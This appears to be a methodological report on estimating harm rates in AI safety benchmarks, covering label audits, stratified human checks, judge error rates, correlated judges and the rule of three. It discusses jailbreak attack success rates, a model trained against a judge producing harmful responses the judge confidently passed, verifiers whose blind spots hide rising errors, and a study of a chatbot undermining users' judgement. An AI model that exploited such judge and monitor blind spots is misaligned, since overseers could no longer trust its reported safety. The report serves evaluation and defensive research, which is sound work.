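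Items also differ in difficulty. If half are so clear that nobody mislabels them and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses, two annotators again agree 75% of the time, but taking a majority vote does not make the labels on the hard half more accurate.

| What lies behind 75% agreement | One annotator's error rate | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all items equally hard | 15% | 6% |
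| A shared mistake on 10% of items | 25% | 17% |
| Half the items clear, half guesswork | 25% | 25% |

The calculation also assumes that people err equally often on harmful and harmless items, which the prevalence effect makes unlikely. Even if they did, an error rate of 6% would be far too high for measuring rare harm. If 1% of items were truly harmful, the majority vote of three people would label 6.7% as harmful.

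The remaining assumption is that a right answer exists. If informed people disagree about the "guesswork" items, the 25% measures their disagreement rather than an error rate.

### Audits of published labels

Several teams have rechecked existing labels, and the share they changed ranges from 0.5% to nearly 15%. The teams chose the items for review in very different ways, so these figures should not be read as error rates.

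Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a judge in which models use policy documents to argue for and against a response, and another model call then gives the verdict. They reviewed cases where its verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and flipped the label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They flipped 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in their ToxicChat sample.

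Because people reviewed only disputed items, the audit could not find mistakes that CourtGuard and the original label shared. Requiring unanimity also kept the number of flips down. But the auditors were assessing CourtGuard's argument, which may have persuaded them to accept more flips than they would have made alone. Every flip adopted CourtGuard's verdict, so flipping was bound to improve its score. The accuracy of one version on ToxicChat rose from 72% to 86%, a gain almost equal to the flip rate, so the gain is not independent evidence that CourtGuard is accurate.

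Some flips look right, as when the auditors changed a factual description of the foxglove plant, which included a warning that it can be toxic, from unsafe to safe. Others are debatable. When a user asked how to find "chop shops", where thieves dismantle stolen cars, the response suggested asking the police, the vehicle licensing office and salvage yards, and the auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues refer to "label noise" but explain that flips often reflect different policies and do not mean the original benchmark was wrong. For example, some ToxicChat items have an empty response, which is harmless under a standard that judges responses, even if the prompt was toxic.

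For GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails and ToxicChat, under a new standard with 15 categories of harm. Three models first labelled every item, and the researchers accepted the labels for the 20,133 items where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. People labelled only the other 12,327, or 38%. That figure is the rate of disagreement among the models and doesn't directly measure errors in the original labels. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, although models alone labelled 62% of the items. In a different task, Kohli's nine models were wrong on about 9% of their unanimous verdicts. At that rate, about 1,800 of the accepted labels would be wrong.

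In the ATBench audit, two reviewers examined each of the 1,000 records and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but they made 165 changes to the finer labels, in 129 unsafe records, about a quarter of the unsafe total. Few verdicts changed partly because the researchers had planned each record to be safe or unsafe and had already filtered out records whose labels did not fit, so few doubtful cases can have remained. The reviewers also came from the research team and could see the labels they were checking.

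| Audit | Items people reviewed | What they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | Items where the judge disputed the label | Whether the judge's reasoning was right | 14.67% of BeaverTails and 14.44% of ToxicChat labels flipped |
| GuardZoo | Items where three models did not fully agree | Which label fits a new standard | 12,327 labels from people |
| ATBench | All items | Whether the record supports the existing label | 0.5% of verdicts changed |

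The CourtGuard team judged existing BeaverTails data by a new standard, while the ATBench team checked its new data against the standard used to create it. These results therefore do not show that BeaverTails has about 30 times as many errors as ATBench.

An audit meant to estimate an error rate needs a random sample, an unchanged standard and reviewers who cannot see the existing answer. The audit for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* comes close to meeting these requirements. It randomly sampled 400 of 6,913 items. On the check with the lowest pass rate, out of four, the 95% interval for that rate was 87.5% to 93.2%. But the reviewers took the original labels as correct and checked only what the researchers had derived from them.

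### One label or the spread of opinion

Even careful annotators with a clear standard disagree to some extent. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that safety data should record this disagreement. They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced across ethnic and age groups, to rate the same 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They kept the ratings from 104 people after quality checks. Another 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. Most datasets at the time had three to five ratings per conversation.

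They argued that people's experiences shape what they regard as harmful, so a single "ground truth" can hide the views of whole groups. If a remark insults a minority, for example, a majority vote may override the people it insults. Keeping every vote also shows which items are contested, but it does not separate sincere disagreement from poor work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people, some for answering suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. The second check could also remove someone who sincerely judged every conversation safe.

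A single label per item is best justified when annotators judge whether a response violates a written standard. Their personal views are then irrelevant, and disagreement usually means that someone has misread the standard or that it needs rewriting. The usual formulas for sensitivity and false positive rate also require one reference label per item. If annotators record their reasons, a team can still settle misunderstandings by discussion and preserve disagreements about values.

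CASE-Bench falls between the two approaches. Sun and colleagues decided how many people to recruit using a power analysis, which calculates how much data is needed to detect a given effect. Each of the 900 items has about 21 raters. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* release scores models on whether they match the majority label, so an item on which raters split 11 to 10 counts as much as a unanimous one. With 21 raters, the 95% margin of error on an even split is about 21 percentage points, so another group of raters could easily reverse an 11-to-10 result.

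The choice can change a harm rate more than the difference between two systems. Suppose that ten people rate each of 1,000 responses, with these invented results:

| Raters who call the response harmful | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 |
| 6 of 10 | 20 |
| 3 of 10 | 40 |
| 1 of 10 | 130 |
| 0 of 10 | 800 |

The harm rate is 1.0% if a response counts as harmful only when all raters agree, 3.0% by majority vote, and 20% if one harmful vote is enough. The average share of harmful votes is 4.7%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call a randomly chosen response harmful. All four figures correctly summarize the same votes, so researchers have to state which one they report, and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

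Another option is to add a third category, such as the classifier Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label for responses that could become risky or offensive depending on the context or audience. This avoids forcing a choice between safe and unsafe, but the harm rate then depends on whether controversial responses count as harmful. A benchmark can report the rate both ways, much as ASSEBench provides strict and lenient labels.

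If the labels are meant to measure average opinion, the choice of rater adds uncertainty. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online comments, treats each human label as one draw from the people who could have rated that comment, and adds a term to the confidence interval to account for this uncertainty.

Recording the spread of opinion on each response takes many labels, which is a problem when few are available. With 21 raters per response, 400 labels cover only 19 responses. At a harm rate of 1%, there is an 83% chance that none of the 19 is harmful. Collecting one or two labels for every sampled response, and more only for those that someone flags, uses fewer labels per response but misses any harmful response that the first annotators don't flag.

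## Checking the automatic labels against people

Human labels show how accurate an automatic judge is only on the kinds of response that people check. A team that can check 400 responses therefore has to choose which kinds to include, and that choice affects which of the judge's errors it finds.

### Which responses to check

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, so error rates in the sample directly estimate error rates in the whole benchmark. But in the running example, a random sample of 400 responses would include only about 12 flagged ones, too few to measure precision.

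Having people check 200 flagged responses measures the judge's precision to within about seven percentage points, but it doesn't measure how many harmful responses the judge missed. A judge that flags only one in every hundred harmful responses can still have perfect precision if it flags no harmless ones.

Many judges return a probability along with the verdict, so another option is to have people check the responses with the least certain verdicts. This usually finds more mistakes per check, which helps in repairing individual labels or finding gaps in the written standard. It is a poor way to measure the judge's overall accuracy, because uncertain verdicts are wrong more often than the rest, and the confident verdicts, usually the great majority, go unchecked.

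Stratified sampling is often better for measurement. The team draws separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses, choosing how many to check in each group, and then weights each sample's results by the total number of responses in that group. It knows these totals because the judge has already labelled every response.

### Weighting the 400 checks

Suppose people check a random 200 of the 3,000 flagged responses and a random 200 of the 97,000 unflagged ones. They find 120 harmful responses in the first sample and one in the second. Each checked response represents 15 responses if it was flagged (3,000 / 200) and 485 if it was not (97,000 / 200).

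| | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 120 of 200 | 15 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Judge does not flag | 1 of 200 | 485 | 485 | 96,515 |
| Total | | | 2,285 | 97,715 |

The judge's precision is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Its estimated sensitivity is 1,800 out of 2,285, or about 79%, and its estimated false positive rate is 1,200 out of 97,715, or about 1.2%.

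Without the weights, the estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate would both be far too high, because flagged responses make up half of the sample but only 3% of the benchmark. The judge flagged 120 of the 121 harmful responses in the sample, which would give a sensitivity of 99%, and 80 of the 279 harmless ones, which would give a false positive rate of 29%.

The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the one harmful response among the unflagged 200:

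| Harmful responses found among 200 unflagged | Estimated misses in the benchmark | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 485 | 79% |
| 2 | 970 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,455 | 55% |

Chance alone could easily produce any of the first three rows. If 485 of the unflagged responses were harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Precision does not depend on how many harmful responses the sample contains, and the false positive rate stays at about 1.2% in every row.

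A mistake by the annotator has the same effect. Someone who wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful would mark about two of the 200 unflagged responses, which would add 970 nonexistent misses to the estimate. At least one other person should label any unflagged response the first annotator calls harmful. Some of the responses the first annotator called harmless also need a second label, because rechecking only the ones called harmful can lower the estimate but never raise it. The team should also mix the two samples and hide the judge's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence the annotators.

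An even split between the groups is not always best. To estimate the total number of harmful responses as precisely as possible, survey statisticians allocate checks in proportion to

group size × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of the group that is harmful. This gives 3,000 × 0.49 = 1,470 for the flagged group and 97,000 × 0.0705 = 6,840 for the unflagged group, so the best division of 400 checks would be about 71 flagged and 329 unflagged. The margin of error for the total would be about a sixth smaller than with an even split, but the margin for precision would grow from about 7 to 11 percentage points. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, a team can estimate it from a small pilot sample.

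### What checks of safety judges have found

Published checks show that safety judges vary widely, even on the same responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 responses to HarmBench requests. Three people labelled each response, and their majority label was the reference. One judge was the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task. The other three were small open-weight chat models given short instructions. The flagged rates below are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity (also called recall), which also imply that people labelled about 45% of the responses harmful.

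| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

A benchmark could therefore report an attack success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. Checking precision alone would not reveal this problem, because the two judges that missed the most harm also had the highest precision.

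The comparison doesn't show that trained classifiers are better than chat models in general. Gao tested none of the leading commercial models and did not tune the instructions, and HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate their own classifier. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses, so if 1% of responses were harmful, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

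The research organisation FAR.AI, which tests how well the safeguards of leading models prevent help with weapons and cyberattacks, checked a more recent judge. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The judge flagged a response only if all three scores were high enough. Members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 responses, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 89.0%.

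Despite that agreement, the judge missed harmful responses far more often than it flagged harmless ones. It missed 58 of 246 harmful responses (23.6%) and wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless ones (2.3%). In biology, it missed 20 of 60 harmful responses (33%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 46%), and in cybersecurity it missed 5 of 44 (11%). A judge that flags a response only when three scores are high will tend to raise few false alarms and miss many harmful responses.

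The sample design makes the 23.6% miss rate hard to interpret. Of the 600 responses, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Timm and colleagues balanced these between responses that the judge flagged (194) and responses that it passed (206). All 58 misses were among the 206, so people found harm in 28% of the responses that the judge had passed. The published rates are unweighted proportions of the sample. If the judge had flagged only 20% of all the responses from these two models, weighting would raise the share of harmful responses it missed from 24% to about 54%.

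The other 200 responses were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After review, the team considered none of them harmful, so the 200 human labels give no estimate of the judge's sensitivity on these two models.

Timm and colleagues also had reviewers relabel the 84 responses on which the judge's label and the first human label differed, without showing them either label. The reviewers changed 18 of the human labels, so some of the judge's apparent errors had been human errors. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%, and the share of harmful responses the judge missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. But as in the CourtGuard audit, reviewing only the disagreements could not lower the judge's score.

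### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Some papers understate error rates by dividing by all the checked responses instead of only the harmful or harmless ones. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses, and the judge missed 26 harmful ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 out of 270. Its reported precision implies that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The false positive rate, reported as 3.7%, is also about 13% when calculated from the about 75 harmless responses.

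The judge mislabeled 13% of harmful responses and 13% of harmless ones. Because about 72% of the checked sample was harmful, the judge missed more harmful responses than it wrongly flagged harmless ones, and the researchers therefore describe their attack success rates as lower bounds. At these error rates, however, the judge understates harm only when more than half of the responses are harmful, and overstates it when fewer than half are.

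*SARSteer* (2025), on a safety method for models that take audio input, describes a check of 500 responses in which the automatic judge made 43 false alarms and only three misses. The false alarms often occurred because the topic was dangerous, even though the response was safe. The paper reports a miss rate of 3 out of 500, though only the 186 harmful responses could have been missed.

An automatic judge's error rates can also differ between two versions of the same system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. A human annotator labelled 855 pairs of responses. The judge's false positive rate was 4.5% without memory and 16.5% with it. Adding memory raised the share of unsafe responses from 10% to 21% based on the human labels (11 percentage points), and from 13% to 34% based on the judge's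 labels (about 20 points).

| Check | Responses | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (13.7%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 855 | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
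| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

These judges used different standards on different responses, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show that a team can't assume which way its judge will err and has to measure that judge on the team's own responses.

### When the judge decides the result

The choice of judge can change a reported rate by more than most differences between systems. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn conversations designed to draw out harmful responses. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the attack success rate was 73.5% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 43.9% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both recent safety classifiers. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 75.2% and 42.9%. With an older pair of judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, the rates for the DeepSeek model differed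 by 57 percentage points.

Human labels help to explain the larger gap. On a sample of the DeepSeek model's responses, people agreed with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time and with the GPT judge only 13.4%. The published agreement, kappa and false positive rates together imply that about 90% of these responses were harmful, and that Llama Guard flagged about 81% of the harmful ones while the GPT judge flagged about 4%. On responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the GPT judge agreed with people 88.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Llama Guard.

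These figures probably don't apply to the full benchmark. The GPT judge flagged about 3% of the DeepSeek responses that people checked but 26.6% of all DeepSeek responses, so either the checked responses were unrepresentative or the two percentages came from different judges. The paper calls the judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

Some small judge models label almost no responses as harmful. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight models label the same responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Of 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 that way. The small model mostly labelled harmful answers as evasion, especially when they were presented as fiction or history.

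Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the responses, only 6.4 points more than if it had labeled every response a refusal. Two other small models also labeled very few responses as compliant. Size doesn't fully explain this, because gpt-oss-20b labeled slightly more responses as compliant than the much larger gpt-oss-120b did.

Bin Safi suggests publishing how many responses the judge put in each class, which takes no extra work. Hundreds of evasions and no compliance are a clear sign that something is wrong. But the counts don't give the correct number, and the main judge may also have undercounted compliance. Four people labelled samples from two sets of 900 responses, and Bin Safi weighted their labels to represent the full sets. People found compliance in 27.1% and 28.2% of responses, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the main judge on the same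 items.

Those human estimates are rough. Because the responses were weighted unequally, the 99 and 89 rated responses were about as informative as simple random samples of 59 and 33 (their effective sample sizes). With an effective sample size of 33, the margin of error around 28.2% is about 15 percentage points.

Errors also vary by subject, as the biology results on the AI Security Leaderboard suggest. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges were less consistent on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence. The comparison had no reference labels, so it could not measure how often the judges were right. If a judge is less sensitive in one category, its average sensitivity across all categories will be too high for that category and will change with the mix of prompts.

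### Reviewing only the uncertain verdicts

When people can check only some of the items, having them review the labels the judge is least confident about can still leave many errors in the rest. *Safety-Flag* (Hu) tested this approach on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models labelled each item and gave a confidence score. On average, 26% of their labels were wrong. When the half with the lowest confidence was set aside for human review, the error rate on the remaining half was 15%.

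If people reviewed the half of the items on which the model was less confident, and made no mistakes, the error rate over all items would fall to about 7.5%. Reviewing a randomly chosen half would reduce it to 13%, so confidence helps to find errors. But the benefit depends on the model. The error rate on the confident half was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items.

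The models were also much too confident. Their stated confidence averaged 94%, while their accuracy averaged 74%. A standard adjustment called temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, brought confidence much closer to accuracy. But it does not change which items the model is least sure about, so reviewers would see the same items and miss the same errors.

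Reviewing half of the items is also far beyond the budget in the running example. A common way to save money is to send the uncertain responses to a stronger model instead. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement in *Jev-as-a-Reward* using Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability and no explanation. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%, and as uncertain otherwise.

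Jev was uncertain about 19.4% of 1,609 human-labeled responses from the WildGuard test set. It made no confident false alarms, but it confidently labeled 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) as harmless. Sending only the uncertain responses to a stronger model would not correct those 30 errors. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed a second check.

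The researchers also tested whether stronger judges would catch such misses if they saw them. Two people labelled 200 responses that a Llama model had produced while being trained to score well with Jev. According to the final human labels, ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. Among the responses that Jev was uncertain about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones.

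Ten responses are very few, and the human labels were doubtful. The two annotators' kappa was 0.21, and no confident miss was labeled harmful by both. When they disagreed, the final label was that of one designated annotator. The stronger judges may consistently miss some kinds of harm, or these may be borderline cases on which the models' answer is as defensible as the annotator's. The 30 misses in the WildGuard test set are better evidence that confident errors exist, since they come from a larger set with existing human labels.

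### Why more judges do not replace human checks

Another way to save human effort is to rely on the combined verdict of several automatic judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, labels a response unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. But voting does not correct errors that most of the judges share.

Lee and colleagues' data show how large that problem can be. When they compared Jev with Llama Guard 3 at the same rate of uncertain verdicts, Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful responses, including 15 of Jev's 30 misses. If the two judges had erred independently, they would have shared only about three. The full counts for the 267 harmful responses are:

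| | Llama Guard 3 flags or is uncertain | Llama Guard 3 confidently passes |
|---|---|---|
| Jev flags or is uncertain | 223 | 14 |
| Jev confidently passes | 15 | 15 |

Adding Llama Guard 3 would halve the number of harmful responses that pass unnoticed, but 15 would remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. If the surveys are independent, the estimate is the number seen only by the first times the number seen only by the second, divided by the number seen by both. For the two judges, this gives 14 × 15 / 223, or about one missed response instead of the true 15. A team could find the true number only by having people check responses that both judges had passed.

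More capable judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes a test in which judges chose the better response in each of 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, the three are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly worse than the average judge.

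Making the panel more varied by combining six leading models with five small open-weight ones helped a little. It raised the effective number of judges on these data from about 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%. In Kohli's tests on language inference, voting methods that give more weight to more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

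A more expensive second judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao, 2026) compared Jev with chat models that graded responses against written criteria. The chat models cost at least 16 times as much, but most of their errors were in the same places as Jev's.

A second judge can also label harmless responses as harmful. The responses checked in Lee and colleagues' audit included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial. Only eight of these were harmful according to the final human labels. Using Qwen3Guard's labels as the reference would have overstated the number of Jev's confident misses in this group more than sevenfold.

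A team that monitors a system only through its judge may not notice the judge getting worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap model answers questions and a second model, the verifier, decides which answers to accept. The error rate calculated from the verifier's own decisions stayed at about 3% while the true error rate rose as high as 32%, because wrong answers that the verifier accepted were counted as correct.

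Weighting is especially important when people check responses that every judge has passed, because harm is usually rare among them. Lee and colleagues' sample included 98 responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard considered safe, and the human labels imply that two of them, or 2%, were harmful. But in the full pool, 94.5% of such responses were refusals, and the sample deliberately included only 15 of those. After weighting, the estimated rate was 0.1%.

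A team can still give extra attention to uncertain verdicts by treating them as a separate group. Suppose the judge in the running example was unsure about 7,000 of the 97,000 responses it did not flag. The team could check 100 flagged responses, 100 uncertain ones and 200 of the 90,000 that the judge confidently passed, with weights of 30, 70 and 450 respectively. Checking more of the uncertain group would improve the estimate for those 7,000 responses but not for the other 90,000. Even if people find no harm in the 200 confident passes they check, hundreds of the rest could be harmful.

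## What a very small human-checked sample can show about rare harms

The 400 checks in the running example cover 0.4% of the 100,000 responses. If the benchmark had ten million responses, the same checks would cover 0.004% but be almost as informative. What a random sample can show depends on how many items people check and how many harmful ones they find, which is often none when harm is rare.

### Why the percentage checked hardly matters

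If people check *n* randomly chosen items out of *N*, the standard error of the estimated harm rate *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

Only the second factor depends on the size of the benchmark. With 400 checks, that factor is 0.98 for 10,000 items and almost exactly 1 for ten million. At a harm rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is 2.9 percentage points in both cases. Benchmark size matters only when people check a large share of the items. Even when they check a quarter, the margin is just 13% narrower than it would be with the same number of checks on a much larger benchmark.

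The number of harmful items in the sample matters much more. If harm is rare and people find *k* harmful items, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √*k*. With 100 harmful items, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, and with four it is about half.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found three failures in 90 cases, or 3.3%, with an interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. The two rates are nearly the same, but the top of the interval is about three times the bottom for all 360 cases and nearly 14 times the bottom for Claude's 90.

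The table applies this to random checks at different harm rates. The last column gives the number of checks needed for a margin of error of one fifth of the harm rate, such as 1% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

| Harm rate | Harmful items expected in 400 checks | Chance that 400 checks contain none | Checks needed for a margin of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | Almost zero | 860 |
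| 1% | 4 | 2% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% | 960,000 |

If 0.1% of items are harmful, a human-checked sample of 400 will contain no harmful items about two times in three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), giving an estimated harm rate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate will be at least 1 in 400, or 0.25%, which is two and a half times the true rate.

### The rule of three

Finding no harmful items still gives some information, because it makes high harm rates implausible. If the harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent checks contain no harmful item is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

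(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

With 400 checks and no harmful items found, the upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%, so up to 750 of the 100,000 responses could be harmful. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows for 2.5% on each side, has a slightly higher upper limit of about 3.7/*n*. The bound is much weaker for individual parts of the benchmark. If the 400 checks are spread evenly over 12 hazard categories, each category gets about 33, and one with no harmful items found could still have a harm rate of up to about 9%.

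The bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, but people sometimes use it as an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators recommend the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and they sometimes use it to assign a frequency to one that doctors first reported after the drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect not seen in trials look more common than it is. A trial with 3,000 patients gives a bound of one in 1,000 even if the true rate is one in a million.

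The rule also assumes that the checks are random and independent and that the human labels are correct. Because of the prevalence effect, annotators may well miss some of the few harmful items they see. If they recognise only 60% of them, 3/*n* is a bound only on the rate of harm they would recognise, and the bound on the true rate is 5/*n*, or 1.25% for 400 checks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a benchmark result with no harmful responses should change someone's mind. Suppose a system's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the two seem equally likely. If 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, produce no harmful responses, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 43%. In that second case, one harmful response among the 520 would raise the probability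 from 50% to 61%, a larger change than finding none.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones. The harm rate in these calculations is the rate the scoring method can detect. A judge that misses half of the harmful responses halves that rate, so a test that finds no harm needs about twice as many prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

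The rule of three also applies to a judge's mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.01%, a team must test it on 3/0.0001, or 30,000, harmless items without it wrongly flagging any. If it wrongly flags one, the team needs about 47,000 items. If the judge makes no mistakes on 400 harmless items, the team can conclude only that its false positive rate is probably below 0.75%.

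### How errors add up in the flagged rate

A false positive rate of 0.75% may sound good enough, but at a harm rate of 0.1% even a much lower one distorts the result. Suppose that 1,000 of a million responses are harmful, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the harmful responses and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 1,899 flags, a flagged rate of 0.19%, which is 90% too high. In general,

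flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + false positive rate × (1 − harm rate).

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers to explain why their team at Pinterest worries more about false alarms than about misses. At this harm rate, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 50% reduces the overstatement from 90% to 50%. Doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% instead raises the overstatement from 90% to 190%.

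The same judge can be nearly perfect at one harm rate and useless at another:

| Harm rate | Flagged rate | Error in the reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 9% too low | 99% |
| 1% | 0.999% | Almost none | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 90% too high | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | Almost 11 times the true rate | 8% |

As harm becomes rarer, the flagged rate levels off near the false positive rate. If a safety fix halves the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the flagged rate falls by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%.

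Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the harm rate, but a small sample may not be enough to estimate them. To estimate the false positive rate, people only need to check flagged items, not 30,000 harmless ones. If they check 200 of the 1,899 flags and find 106 wrong, the judge has made about 1,000 false alarms, so its false positive rate is about 0.10%, give or take about 0.01 percentage points.

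Misses are much harder to measure. The judge missed 100 harmful responses among the 998,101 it did not flag, so a random sample of 400 unflagged responses has a 96% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7,500 misses. Since the judge caught about 900 harmful responses, its sensitivity could then be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

### 1.5 million conversations and 50 checks

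These limits apply to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a large study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers searched 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude was undermining its users' judgement. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales measured the potential for harm, such as leading the user to false beliefs, and four measured conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot.

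The most common severe harm was "reality distortion potential", which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. The researchers calculated that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases.

To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 judgements. The problem with this sample is how the conversations were chosen, not that 50 is only about 0.003% of the 1.5 million conversations behind the published rates. The 50 came from a separate set that users had submitted as feedback. The researchers kept only English conversations and deliberately included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. To protect users' privacy, nobody read any of the 1.5 million.

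Opus gave the same rating as the person in 260 of 350 judgements (74.3%), and 337 of its ratings (96.3%) were at most one level away from the person's. The second figure, called "within-one accuracy", counts "severe" as correct when the person chose "moderate", even though that mistake would inflate the severe rate. When harm is rare, a model can easily score well on this measure, as it can on overall accuracy. On ordinary traffic, a model that rated every conversation "mild" could have a within-one accuracy above 99.9% for reality distortion.

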